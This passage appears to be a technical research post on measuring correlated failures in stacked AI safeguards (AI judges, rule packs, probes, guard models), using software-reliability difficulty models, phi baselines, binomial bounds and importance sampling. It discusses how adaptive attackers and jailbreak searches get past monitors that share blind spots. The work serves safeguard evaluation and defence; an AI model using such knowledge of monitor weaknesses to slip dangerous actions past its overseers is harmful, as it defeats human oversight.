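Even this limited use of multiplication fails against an adaptive attacker. As Yang points out, someone who knows the rules can write actions that no rule matches. Only the judges can then catch those actions. If rewording the actions made them no easier for Haiku to catch, a stack with Haiku as the only judge would miss at least 13.6% of them, compared with the 1.9% that multiplication predicts.

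## Shared weaknesses or harder attacks

Two judges that miss many of the same dangerous actions may share a weakness, such as a kind of damage that neither recognises. But some actions may be hard for any safeguard to recognise, which would make the judges' misses overlap even without a shared weakness. Counts of joint misses can look the same in both cases. In the 1980s, software reliability researchers worked out that difficulty alone can produce a lot of overlap.

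### Safeguards that fail independently on each attack

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied programs that separate teams write to the same requirements. They defined an input's difficulty as the share of all the programs the teams might have written that would fail on it. For safeguards, the difficulty θ(x) of an attack x is the chance that a safeguard picked at random from those a developer might have built would miss x. Only the choice of safeguard is random, because a given filter always returns the same verdict on the same text.

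Suppose a developer has two teams each build a safeguard, with no contact between them. Each safeguard misses attack x with probability θ(x). The safeguards fail independently on any given attack, so both miss x with probability θ(x)².

A deployed stack faces many attacks, so its bypass rates are averages over all of them:

per-layer rate p = average of θ(x)

joint rate = average of θ(x)²

The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, which measures how widely it varies. This gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

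joint rate = p² + variance of θ

The p² is what multiplying the per-layer rates predicts. A variance can't be negative, so the joint rate is never lower than that, and it is higher whenever some attacks are more difficult than others. Dividing by p gives the conditional rate:

conditional rate = p + (variance of θ ÷ p)

For example, suppose 90% of attacks are easy to stop, and each safeguard misses them with probability 0.02. The other 10% are hard, and each safeguard misses them with probability 0.82. Out of 10,000 attacks:

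| | Attacks | Missed by the first layer | Missed by both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy to stop** | 9,000 | 180 | 3.6 |
| **Hard to stop** | 1,000 | 820 | 672.4 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 1,000 | 676 |

Each layer's bypass rate is 10%, so multiplying the two rates predicts a joint rate of 1%. The actual joint rate is 6.8%, which means 68% of the attacks that bypass the first layer also bypass the second. The 5.8-percentage-point difference is the variance of θ, an attack's probability of bypassing each layer. It arises because the first layer stops most of the easy attacks, so 820 of the 1,000 attacks that reach the second layer are hard ones.

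A third layer built in the same way would miss 82% of the 676 attacks that got past the first two, because nearly all of them are hard. The conditional bypass rate therefore climbs from 10% to 68% to 82% as layers are added, even though no weakness links any two layers in particular. The rates for Yang's three Claude judges climbed similarly, from 10.5% to 49% to 90%.

Variation in difficulty among attacks, rather than their average difficulty, causes the excess joint failures. If two layers each missed every attack with probability 0.5, they would be terrible safeguards, but they would fail independently. If both always caught the same 99% of attacks and always missed the other 1%, each would look excellent alone, but the second would add nothing. Eckhardt and Lee proved that independence requires every input that can occur to be equally difficult, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

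The variation doesn't have to be large to matter. In one of their hypothetical cases, the average program failed on 0.02% of inputs, and no input caused more than 10% of the possible programs to fail. If failures had been independent, a majority vote of five programs would have failed on fewer than one in a billion inputs. Because difficulty varied, reaching that failure rate took seventeen programs.

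The same reasoning applies to hardware. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a 1987 model by Hughes in which operating conditions take the place of inputs. If one of two emergency cooling pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably harsh, so the other pump is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, some conditions stop every pump and the rest stop none, so the second pump is useless.

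Eckhardt and Lee's equation is of limited use because it describes an average over all the pairs a developer might have built, and a particular pair may overlap much less, or not at all. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing a coin, since two heads in two tosses don't show that the coin is biased. Littlewood and colleagues add that engineers can rarely estimate θ(x), because they would need many separately built programs for the same job. AI developers can do a little better by running several existing safeguards on an attack and counting how many miss it, but the estimate depends on which safeguards they choose.

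### Attacks that are hard for only one layer

The equation assumes that the same attacks are difficult for both layers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. They let each development method have its own difficulties, so an input that often defeats programs written by method A may rarely defeat those written by method B. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together:

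joint rate = pA × pB + covariance of θA and θB

conditional rate of B, given a bypass of A = pB + (covariance ÷ pA)

Covariance is negative when attacks that are hard for one layer to stop tend to be easy for the other. The two layers then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

If a different 10% of attacks were hard for the second layer in the example, 80% of attacks would be easy for both layers, 10% would be hard only for the first and 10% would be hard only for the second. Each layer would still miss 10% overall. The joint rate would be 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.82 × 0.02, or 0.36%, and the conditional rate would fall from 68% to 3.6%.

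Intermediate cases fall on a straight line between these two:

| First layer's hard attacks that are also hard for the second | Joint rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|
| **All** | 6.8% | 68% |
| **Half** | 3.6% | 36% |
| **One in ten** | 1.0% | 10% |
| **None** | 0.36% | 3.6% |

The layers are independent in the third row because one in ten is also the overall share of hard attacks, so knowing how hard an attack is for one layer doesn't help predict how hard it is for the other. Testing each layer separately would give 10% in every row.

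Littlewood and colleagues wrote that the negative case might be "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity", and that nobody could then justify assuming it in a real application. The only negative covariance they cite comes from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they call contrived. They expected the difficulties of real methods to differ but be positively related, which would put most pairs between the first and third rows.

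Even then, diversity helps if the methods are equally good on average. Littlewood and Miller proved that if any one component can prevent failure, and all else is equal, a developer should spread the components as evenly as possible over the available methods. With five layers and three methods, a 2-2-1 split is better than 3-1-1. A safeguard stack is such a system, but "all else equal" includes equal per-layer bypass rates, which real safeguards seldom have.

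### How well two runs of one attack agree

To find out whether safeguards share weaknesses, we need to know how much the sets of successful requests overlap when there are no safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this by running an automated attack with 100 harmful requests against Vicuna-7B without safeguards. They ran the attack three times, each from a different random starting point, and recorded which requests succeeded each time.

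The three possible pairs of lists had phi coefficients of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. No safeguard was present, so this agreement can't come from a weakness that safeguards share. It comes mainly from differences between requests, because attempts often succeed on some and hardly ever on others. Eckhardt and Lee's equation applies here too, with the two runs in place of the two layers. If 74% of attempts succeed, a phi of 0.62 implies that the chance of success varies between requests with a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points.

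Alotaibi and Ahmed then compared the attack results for each pair of safeguards. No pair had a phi clearly above the 0.62 baseline. For the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model, phi ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which would suggest substantial shared weakness if there were no baseline to compare it with. Only five pairs were above the baseline, by at most 0.026, while the three baseline estimates differ by up to 0.094 and the typical confidence interval for a pair was 0.34 wide. The six pairs with the guard model had a phi of at most 0.11, because so few attacks got past the guard that there was little to correlate.

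Five of the six safeguards in these pairs barely changed attack success. Comparing two of those five is much like comparing two runs against the unprotected model, so their pairs were bound to have a phi near 0.62. Only the altered copies had a clear effect, and the five pairs that included them had the lowest values, from 0.49 to 0.55. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that a phi of 0.6 between two safeguards doesn't prove a shared weakness, but it is much weaker evidence that effective safeguards have no shared weaknesses.

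The baseline can be unstable. On the more cautious Llama-2-7B, where about 15 of the 100 requests succeeded, the three estimates of the baseline were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two runs, Alotaibi and Ahmed had only the first estimate, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna-7B. The third run lowered the average to 0.30, and eight pairs exceeded that. A developer who uses this method needs at least three runs, and probably more if attacks seldom succeed.

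### Removing difficulty from the correlation

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried to estimate how much of the association between safeguards comes from difficulty. In their first method, they scored each request by how often it succeeded against the unprotected model, then calculated the correlation between safeguards with this score held fixed. For the 15 safeguard pairs on Vicuna-7B, controlling for the score reduced the average correlation (phi) by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171.

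Their second method fits a model to the results for every safeguard, request and run:

log-odds of success = a(safeguard) + u(request)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each safeguard has its own level, a, and each request has its own value, u, which is the same for every safeguard. The values of u follow a bell curve, and fitting the model means estimating its width. Once u is known, the safeguards fail independently, so this is Eckhardt and Lee's assumption in a form that researchers can fit to data.

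The fitted standard deviation of request difficulty was large, at 2.73. If a typical request succeeds against some safeguard half the time, a request one standard deviation easier for the attacker succeeds 94% of the time, and one that much harder succeeds 6% of the time. Given this spread, the model predicts a phi of 0.487 if the safeguards had only difficulty in common. The observed average was 0.585, so by this method difficulty accounts for 83% of it.

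The two percentages differ partly because the methods define difficulty differently. Three runs against the unprotected model allow only four possible scores per request, so the first method measures difficulty roughly and leaves some of it in the remainder. The second method infers difficulty from the safeguards' results, so it would count a weakness common to all seven as difficulty. It also gives each request a single value of u, so it can't represent Littlewood and Miller's case, in which a request is hard for one layer and easy for another.

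The first method's figure was lower in the other two settings that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested:

| | Phi between runs with no safeguard | Association removed by difficulty | Variation due to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vicuna-7B, first attack method** | 0.62 | 71% | 69% |
| **Vicuna-7B, second attack method** | 0.30 | 48% | 39% |
| **Llama-2-7B, first attack method** | 0.30 | 34% | 50% |

They conclude that the share depends on the model and the attack. Part of the drop may also come from measurement. A difficulty score based on three runs is less reliable when the runs agree less, and adjusting for a less reliable score removes less of the association.

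Alotaibi and Ahmed also define difficulty differently from the 1985 model. They measure how readily the unprotected model complies with a request, and a request the model readily answers can still be easy for a classifier to detect. The 71% therefore mostly reflects how the model's own refusals shape the results of every safeguard around it. A developer can't use it to work out how many attacks are hard to detect.

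The best candidates for a shared weakness were the two probes, which were trained on the same data. They had the highest phi of any pair, both before difficulty was removed (0.646) and after (0.268). But on Vicuna-7B, neither probe blocked any of the attacks aimed at it. The early probe also ranked a random pair of texts correctly 87% of the time when separating two harmless collections of text, but 64% of the time when separating harmful requests from harmless ones. So whatever the probes share is probably not a common criterion for harmfulness.

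Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected safeguards to fail together because they all surround the same model. Their results are consistent with this explanation but can also be explained without it. To test it, someone would have to change the model's safety training while keeping the safeguards fixed, and see whether their failures become less correlated.

### The earlier version of the study

Yang treats a seven-layer study, which found phi values of 0.30 to 0.75, as the closest earlier measurement of correlated failure. That study appears to be an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper. Yang found correlations of similar size among the judges and used the study's lowest value, 0.30, as a provisional threshold below which two layers would count as nearly independent. Yang rejected the threshold because a pair of judges that clearly failed together also fell below it.

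Alotaibi and Ahmed have since reported a second fault in their earlier version, besides the mistaken wording about safeguards failing on the same inputs. That version used the same sequence of random numbers for the attacks on different safeguards. If neither of two safeguards blocks or changes anything, the attack repeats the same search against both and ends with the same prompts. The two lists of successes then differ only where the scoring is inconsistent, and the high phi comes from the shared random numbers.

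In the current version, every search has its own random numbers, and Alotaibi and Ahmed checked that any two searches share at most 2% of their final prompts. They also added the repeated runs with no safeguard. If the range of 0.30 to 0.75 does come from the earlier version, it is a poor guide to other stacks, because that version had no such baseline and its shared random numbers may have inflated the figures. According to Yang, though, the earlier study already included a caveat that the cause of the correlation couldn't be identified.

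### Scoring difficulty by what other safeguards miss

Yang's difficulty score is closer to the 1985 definition. For each pair of judges, it is the fraction of the other layers that missed an action. Leaving out both members of the pair stops their own misses from affecting the score. Yang then calculated how much of the pair's excess joint misses, beyond what multiplication predicts, difficulty could explain:

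| Layers used to score difficulty | Sending an action to a reviewer counts as a catch | Counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| **The other two judges** | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| **The other two judges and the rules** | 31.8% | 48.1% |

The share due to difficulty ranges from 31.8% (95% interval 21% to 42%) to 61.8% (55% to 69%) for the same judges and 560 actions. The intervals don't overlap, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Yang concludes that the data can't determine the share, and that the remainder isn't evidence of a shared weakness.

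Adding the rules lowers the share because an action that the rules miss isn't much more likely to be hard for a judge. The rules' verdicts therefore add noise to the score, and it explains less. But the higher figures aren't necessarily closer to the truth. If all four judges have the same blind spot, the other two judges will miss the same actions as the pair, and the method will label those actions difficult. No choice of scorers can settle whether the cause is a shared weakness or harder attacks, because difficulty in Littlewood and Miller's model is always relative to some group of safeguards, and a weakness common to the whole group counts as difficulty.

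Comparing the judges with the rules is more informative. The rules stopped 28 dangerous actions that all three Claude judges had let through, so those actions were hard for the judges but not for every safeguard. The overlap in what the judges miss is therefore at least partly specific to judges.

Yang also tested whether disguised commands are a weakness the judges share. In 11 of 12 comparisons, two judges were less likely to both miss a disguised action than an undisguised one of similar difficulty, and both statistically significant results were among these 11. Perhaps judges treat a disguise as suspicious. The test rules out only a strong shared weakness, because the stricter definition of disguise covered only 65 of the 560 actions, and no pair of judges jointly missed more than three of them. Also, nobody had written the actions to exploit the judges.

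### What the answer changes in practice

Counting the attacks in a set that get past every layer gives the current stack's bypass rate on that set, whatever causes the layers' misses to overlap. The cause matters when the developer changes a layer or the attacks change.

If two judges miss the same actions because of a weakness that only they share, replacing either with another safeguard should help. If the actions are hard for every judge to catch, a third judge from another company will miss most of them too, and the developer needs a layer that works differently. If they are hard for every available safeguard to stop, no replacement will help much, and the developer has to make some layer better at stopping them.

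In the original example, how far the joint bypass rate falls depends heavily on which attacks a developer works on. If both layers improve until they never miss an easy attack, each layer's bypass rate falls from 10% to 8.2%, but the joint rate barely moves, from 6.76% to 6.72%. If both layers instead halve their chance of missing a hard attack, from 0.82 to 0.41, the joint rate falls to 1.7%. Someone who tracked only the per-layer rates would see gains in both cases and couldn't tell that the first barely lowered the joint rate.

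Attackers drop the attempts that fail, so the mix of attacks also shifts towards hard ones. If only hard ones remained in the example, each layer would miss 82% and both would miss 67%. Phi would fall from 0.64 to zero because the remaining attacks are all equally difficult. The layers would then be independent, but together they would stop only 33% of attacks. A low phi is therefore reassuring only if it was measured on attacks like those the stack will face.

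Alotaibi and Ahmed think the comparison with software reliability fails here, because reliability models assume that inputs arrive with fixed probabilities, while an attacker can look for weaknesses the layers share. Reporting bypass rates separately for easy and hard attacks would let readers recalculate the joint rate for a different mix of the two, but not for attacks nobody has thought of yet.

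### Improving both layers against the same attacks

Developers usually improve their safeguards using the successful attacks they find. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) extend the difficulty models to programs that change in this way. They assume that testing detects every failure on the test inputs and that the programmers fix each one without adding new faults. No input can then become more difficult, so each program improves or stays the same. But the programs may also become more alike, and Popov and Littlewood study this trade-off.

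They found that testing could in principle make the remaining difficulty more or less even, and they left open what determines which. In the example with easy and hard attacks, it became less even. Removing all the easy misses raised the variance of θ slightly and increased the conditional rate from 68% to 82%.

Sharing test attacks between layers creates a further problem, which appears even if all attacks start out equally difficult. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of every kind of attack, independently. Their joint rate is 1%. The developer then collects attacks covering half of all kinds and patches a layer so that it catches everything in that half:

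| Kinds of attack used for patching | First layer | Second layer | Joint rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 10% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| **Half, for the first layer only** | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 10% |
| **The same half for both layers** | 5% | 5% | 0.5% | 10% |
| **A separate random half for each layer** | 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 5% |
| **Opposite halves** | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Patching the second layer against the same attacks as the first halves the second layer's bypass rate but leaves the joint bypass rate unchanged, because the first layer already stops every attack that the second newly catches. Multiplying the new per-layer rates would predict a joint rate of 0.25%, half the true rate. The layers were independent before the patches, but patching both against the same attacks correlated their failures.

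To get the results in the last two rows, the developer would have to find more kinds of attack. If only one half were available, dividing it between the layers would leave each missing 7.5% of attacks. Each layer would look worse than before, but the joint rate would still be 0.5%. The stack's protection depends on how many kinds of attack at least one layer can stop.

Patches are rarely perfect, so duplicating one has some value. If a patch removes only nine tenths of a layer's misses on the attacks it covers, patching the first layer alone gives a joint rate of 0.55%, and patching both gives about 0.51%. A duplicate patch also helps if someone later removes or weakens the first layer. But a developer with limited time would gain more by looking for attacks outside the shared half.

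There is little evidence on how strong this effect is in real systems. Littlewood wrote in 1996 that engineers had hardly any data on whether making each component more reliable also removes the failures they share. Yang's pack of cloud rules, which duplicated what the judges already caught, is a small example from AI safeguards, although the rules weren't written from the test actions. To detect this problem, a developer has to measure the overlap again after each round of patches, using attacks that weren't used to improve either layer. On the attacks used for patching, the joint bypass rate will be close to zero whether or not the stack has become safer against other attacks.

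## What can be inferred from few or no joint bypasses

If no attack in a test gets past both layers, the stack may be safe or the sample may be too small to show otherwise. A small sample is likely when the first layer stops most attacks, because only the attacks that get past it provide evidence about the second layer's conditional bypass rate.

### The sample is the first layer's bypasses

Suppose a developer runs 2,000 attacks. Twenty get past the first layer, and the second layer stops all 20. The sample size for the conditional bypass rate is 20, because the other 1,980 give no information about how the second layer handles attacks that bypass the first.

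If each of the 20 attacks independently has a chance c of getting past the second layer, the chance that none does is (1 − c)^20. That is 36% if c is 5% and 12% if c is 10%, so a test with no joint bypasses is quite compatible with either rate. The usual upper limit is the value of c at which this chance falls to 5%. For n first-layer bypasses and no joint ones:

(1 − c)^n = 0.05, so c = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

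With n = 20, c is 13.9%. This is the exact one-sided 95% upper limit for a binomial count. A developer who always calculates it this way will set the limit below the true rate in at most 5% of tests.

The "rule of three" is a shortcut for the same limit. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − c) ≈ −3.0, and ln(1 − c) is close to −c when c is small, so c is about 3/n. For 20 bypasses the shortcut gives 15%, slightly above the exact figure.

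The limit falls slowly as the sample grows:

| Conditional rate to rule out | First-layer bypasses needed, none of them joint | Attacks needed if the first layer misses 10% | Attacks needed if it misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10% or more** | 29 | 290 | 2,900 |
| **5% or more** | 59 | 590 | 5,900 |
| **1% or more** | 299 | 2,990 | 29,900 |
| **0.1% or more** | 2,995 | 29,950 | 299,500 |

In the example, showing that the conditional rate is below 1% would take about 30,000 attacks. A better first layer raises this number because fewer attacks reach the second layer.

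These sample sizes also assume that the test finds no joint bypasses. A single joint bypass raises the number of first-layer bypasses needed for the 1% limit from 299 to 473. Even if the true conditional rate is 0.5%, half the target, a test with 299 first-layer bypasses has only a 22% chance of finding no joint bypasses. A developer would therefore usually need a much larger test to show that a good second layer meets the target.

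The 2,000 attacks put an upper bound of 0.15% on the joint bypass rate. That may be enough for a developer who expects the same mix of attacks in deployment. But an attacker who has found a reliable way past the first layer will send only attacks that bypass it, and up to 14% of those could succeed.

When there are some joint bypasses, the exact binomial method gives a lower limit too. Yang reports two-sided intervals of this kind for joint miss rates. Applied to the conditional rates in the same data, the method gives:

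| Actions missed by | Also missed by | Count | Conditional rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Haiku** | Opus | 29 of 59 | 49% | 36% to 62% |
| **Haiku** | GPT-5.5 | 6 of 59 | 10% | 4% to 21% |
| **GPT-5.5** | Haiku | 6 of 8 | 75% | 35% to 97% |
| **All four judges** | Rules | 2 of 5 | 40% | 5% to 85% |
| **Rules, on the collection used to tune them** | Haiku | 0 of 8 | 0% | 0% to 37% |

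The study included 560 dangerous actions, but these intervals are wide because each depends on only 5 to 59 actions. Haiku and GPT-5.5 both missed the same six actions, and the interval is much wider when the sample is GPT-5.5's eight misses than when it is Haiku's misses. The last row comes from a collection of 129 dangerous actions, none of which escaped both the rules and a judge. If the layers were independent, we would also expect fewer than one such action, so we can infer almost nothing from the zero about whether the layers overlap.

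### Related attacks and repeated runs

The binomial limit assumes that the attacks are independent. Test sets often break this assumption because they contain several versions of each harmful request, or the tester runs the same attack several times.

A standard correction from survey statistics estimates how many independent attacks a related set is worth:

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

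Here m is the number of attacks per request and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two attacks on the same request. Suppose the 20 first-layer bypasses in the example were five versions each of four requests:

| Correlation within a request | Effective sample | Upper limit on the conditional rate |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 20 | 14% |
| **0.5** | 6.7 | 36% |
| **1** | 4 | 53% |

The correlation has to be estimated from data, because different wordings of a request can get very different results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) used a language model to reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Some rewordings changed the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the chance rose from about one in eight million to 28%. Counting each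 request only once would therefore waste information, but treating its 25 rewordings as independent would overstate how much information they provide.

The phi between repeated runs of the same attack can serve as the correlation for calculating the effective sample size. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked their seven-layer stack around Llama-2-7B 300 times, three times for each of 100 requests, without success. Treating the attempts as independent gives an upper limit of 1.0% on attack success. Runs against the unprotected model had an average phi of 0.30, which would reduce the effective sample to about 187 and raise the limit to 1.6%. If the three runs of each request were perfectly correlated, the effective sample would be 100 and the limit would be 3%. The correlation between runs against the full stack can't be measured because no attack succeeded.

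Alotaibi and Ahmed describe this result as no successful attack found within their search budget. That description is appropriate because none of these limits applies to an attacker who searches longer or differently.

Resampling by request accounts for related attacks without a formula. The tester draws requests at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample has as many requests as the original set, and includes all of a request's attacks and verdicts each time it is drawn. The tester then recalculates the conditional rate, repeats the sampling a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If attacks on the same request tend to succeed or fail together, the results vary more between samples and the interval widens.

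Alotaibi and Ahmed resampled requests 2,000 times for every pair of safeguards, separately in each of three runs on Vicuna-7B. Of the 45 intervals for pairs without the guard model, none lay entirely above the 0.62 baseline from repeated runs, and three lay entirely below it. However, their significance tests for assembled stacks pool the three runs and treat all 300 attempts as independent. If the six-layer stack on Vicuna-7B did worse than forecast on the same requests in every run, its p-value of 0.0018 is too small. The stack did worse than forecast in each run, by 12, 9 and 9 percentage points, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the p-value.

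Resampling is unreliable when joint bypasses are very rare. If the data contain none, every resample also has none, and the interval runs from zero to zero. In Yang's data, two of 560 actions bypassed all five layers, and 13.7% of resamples left out both. Yang treats the results for any stack with five or fewer joint bypasses as bounds only. For a stack with none, the developer can use the exact limit and count each request once, which is cautious but doesn't require estimating a correlation.

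### How much a prior decides

A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which conditional rates seem plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. A beta distribution is convenient because its two parameters, a and b, act like imaginary test results, with a joint bypasses and b attacks that the second layer stopped. After n first-layer bypasses, k of them joint:

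estimated conditional rate = (a + k) ÷ (a + b + n)

When k is zero, the estimate's numerator comes entirely from the prior. The table gives estimates for four priors, with 95% upper limits in brackets:

| Prior | a, b | After 20 bypasses, none joint | After 299 bypasses, none joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All rates equally likely** | 1, 1 | 4.5% (13%) | 0.33% (1.0%) |
| **Jeffreys prior, a common default** | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.4% (9%) | 0.17% (0.6%) |
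| **Layers probably close to independent** | 1, 99 | 0.8% (2.5%) | 0.25% (0.8%) |
| **Layers probably overlap heavily** | 5, 5 | 17% (29%) | 1.6% (2.9%) |

After 20 first-layer bypasses, the estimates differ by a factor of 20. The third prior assumes that the second layer misses 1% of all attacks and that the layers are probably independent. It has as much weight as 100 observed first-layer bypasses, five times the actual number, so its 0.8% estimate mostly reflects the assumption of independence, which the test was meant to check. The fourth prior would be reasonable for two AI judges, given that Opus missed 49% of the actions Haiku missed.

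Even with 299 bypasses, the developer who expected overlap wouldn't accept that the rate is below 1%. A prior can still be useful if it comes from measurements of similar pairs of layers, but then the estimate also depends on how similar they are. Publishing the two counts lets readers apply their own prior.

### When phi stops working

Phi uses all the attacks, but when bypasses are rare, it depends on a few of them just as heavily as a conditional rate does.

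In Yang's cloud collection, Opus and GPT-5.5 had a phi of 1.00 when actions sent to a reviewer counted as caught. Each judge missed only one of the 87 actions, and it was the same one. Phi would have been −0.01 if they had missed different actions, and undefined if either had missed none.

The same weakness explains why the three estimates of the repeated-run baseline on Llama-2-7B, 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, differed so much. If two runs each succeed on 15 of the 100 requests, each request on which both succeed adds about 0.08 to phi. Eight shared successes give a phi of 0.45 and four give 0.14, so a difference of about four shared successes can produce the whole spread.

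With only two runs, Alotaibi and Ahmed would have concluded that no pair of safeguards exceeded the baseline. After the third run, eight pairs exceeded the baseline's average, but none by as much as the baseline estimates differed from each other, so this isn't good evidence of a shared weakness. The data on this model aren't enough to tell whether any pair shares one.

The data are even sparser for the guard model on Llama-2-7B. Pairwise comparisons of its three runs gave phi values of −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704. These values would result if the runs had one, one and two successes, and two of the runs shared one successful request. The average of 0.23 is therefore meaningless as a measure of how consistently attacks bypass the guard.

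When a safeguard is never bypassed in testing, phi is undefined, but the joint bypass rate still has an upper bound. If a layer stops all of 800 independent attacks, its bypass rate is below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. The same bound applies to the joint bypass rate of any stack containing that layer, for attacks of the same kind.

Before attacking Llama-2-7B, Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted that most pairs of safeguards would be unmeasurable on that model, but only the guard model was. The other six safeguards had attack success rates between 5% and 50%, which was enough to calculate phi but not to estimate it precisely. Alotaibi and Ahmed call measuring correlation between effective safeguards an open problem, and suggest first running the attack without safeguards to check whether it succeeds often enough for the comparison to be worthwhile.

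### No correlation detected is not independence

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if two layers were independent. A small sample rarely produces a surprising result, so the test will often find no significant correlation even when the layers tend to miss the same attacks.

To support a claim of independence, a tester can use an equivalence test. The tester first chooses a range of correlations small enough to ignore, then checks whether the data rule out anything outside it. A test at the 5% level requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside that range.

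Yang ran equivalence tests on the rule layer paired with each judge, using an odds ratio between 0.5 and 2 as the range. An odds ratio of 1 means independence. With escalations to a human counted as catches, the results were:

| Rules paired with | Odds ratio | 90% interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 2.19 | 0.31 to 10.02 | 32 |
| **Haiku** | 1.19 | 0.56 to 2.32 | 4.1 |
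| **Opus** | 0.86 | 0.37 to 1.79 | 4.8 |
| **Sonnet** | 0.72 | 0.36 to 1.35 | 3.8 |

None of the four intervals lies within the range, so all four tests failed. The range spans a factor of four, and the intervals for the first three pairs are wider than that, so those tests would have failed even with an estimated odds ratio of exactly 1. The interval for Sonnet is narrow enough to fit, but it extends below 0.5, so the rules and Sonnet may fail together less often than they would by chance.

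The rules missed 75 dangerous actions and Haiku missed 59, so independence predicts about 8 joint misses, and there were 9. But Haiku's interval includes an odds ratio of 2.32, which would give about 14 joint misses with the same individual miss counts. The data are therefore compatible with a joint miss rate almost twice what independence predicts. By a standard approximation, establishing equivalence for this pair would take about 1,600 dangerous actions, nearly three times as many as the study had, even if the layers are independent.

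Counting escalations as misses made one pair, the rules and Sonnet, appear equivalent. Its interval became 0.51 to 1.59, just inside the equivalence range, with a p-value of 0.046. Correcting for the four pairs tested raised the p-value to 0.184, so Yang did not claim equivalence.

Yang also tried a looser range for phi, from −0.30 to 0.30. All four rule pairs passed, but so did the judge pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, which clearly fail together (odds ratio 8.5). Their phi is only 0.15, largely because GPT-5.5 missed so few actions. Yang had committed in advance to checking the test on the judge pairs, and rejected the looser range when this pair passed.

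The advance commitment was not blind, because Yang already knew the rule pairs' odds ratios from analysing an earlier set of verdicts. One of those ratios was 2.19, which is outside the main range, but Yang kept the range. The study detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but it did not establish that they are independent. A developer who multiplies the miss rates of the rules and the judges is therefore assuming independence.

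### Stronger attacks

A stronger attack produces more first-layer bypasses from the same number of attempts. To collect 299 bypasses, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts if 1% get past the first layer, but about 430 if 70% do.

Estimating the conditional bypass rate from stronger substitute attacks assumes that the second layer stops the same share of them as of the attacks it will face in deployment. An attack developed only against the first layer may be easy for the second to stop, which would make the rate look too low. An attack developed against both layers will make the rate look high compared with ordinary misuse. The guard model on Vicuna-7B let through 3% of one automated attack method's attempts and 19% of another's, so the estimate would have depended on which method the tester chose as the substitute.

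Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that searching directly for rare failures may find ones too unusual ever to occur in practice, or may miss real ones by looking in the wrong place or stopping too early. Strong attacks can therefore show that a joint bypass is possible, but they are a poor way to estimate how often one will happen under ordinary use.

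### Weakened safeguards

A tester can also loosen the first layer, for example by raising the score at which a classifier blocks a prompt, so that more attacks reach the second. This assumes the extra attacks are like those that would have got through anyway, but they are probably easier to stop, because the stricter setting stopped them.

The earlier example with easy and hard attacks shows how large the error can be. At the normal setting, the first layer let through 180 easy attacks and 820 hard ones, and the second layer missed 68% of them. If the loosened first layer let through half of the 9,000 easy attacks and the same 820 hard ones, 5,320 attacks would reach the second layer. It would miss 90 easy attacks and about 672 hard ones, or 14% of the total. The larger sample would make this estimate more precise, but 14% is the miss rate at the loosened setting, far below the 68% at the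 normal setting.

Testing at several settings would show whether the conditional rate rises as the first layer gets stricter. A tester could then extend the trend to the normal setting, assuming it continues there.

A method called importance sampling corrects for the weakening. Angell and colleagues use it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed request. They make a version of the model that refuses less often, sample replies from it, and weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to produce it:

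estimated rate = average of (1 if the reply is harmful, otherwise 0) × (its probability under the original model ÷ its probability under the weakened one)

Suppose half of the weakened model's replies are harmful, and each harmful reply is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The original's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the weakened model would contain about 250 harmful ones, while 500 from the original would probably contain none.

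Across five small open models and 313 harmful requests, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Even a low rate of harmful replies matters, because the chance of getting at least one grows with repeated attempts. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples.

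The weakened model must be able to produce every reply the original can, or some harmful replies will never appear in the sample. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing some of the original model's behaviour into the weakened one. If the two models are too different, a few replies with very large weights can dominate the average and make it unreliable. The method also needs access to the model's internals and a judge that recognises harmful replies, so a developer can use it on its own model but an outside tester usually can't.

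Angell and colleagues tested single models without other safeguards. The same formula would give a joint bypass rate for the model's refusals and an output check if the tester counted only harmful replies that the check let through. The weakened model would have to produce enough of these replies, and a model weakened only in its refusals might not.

### Staged sampling

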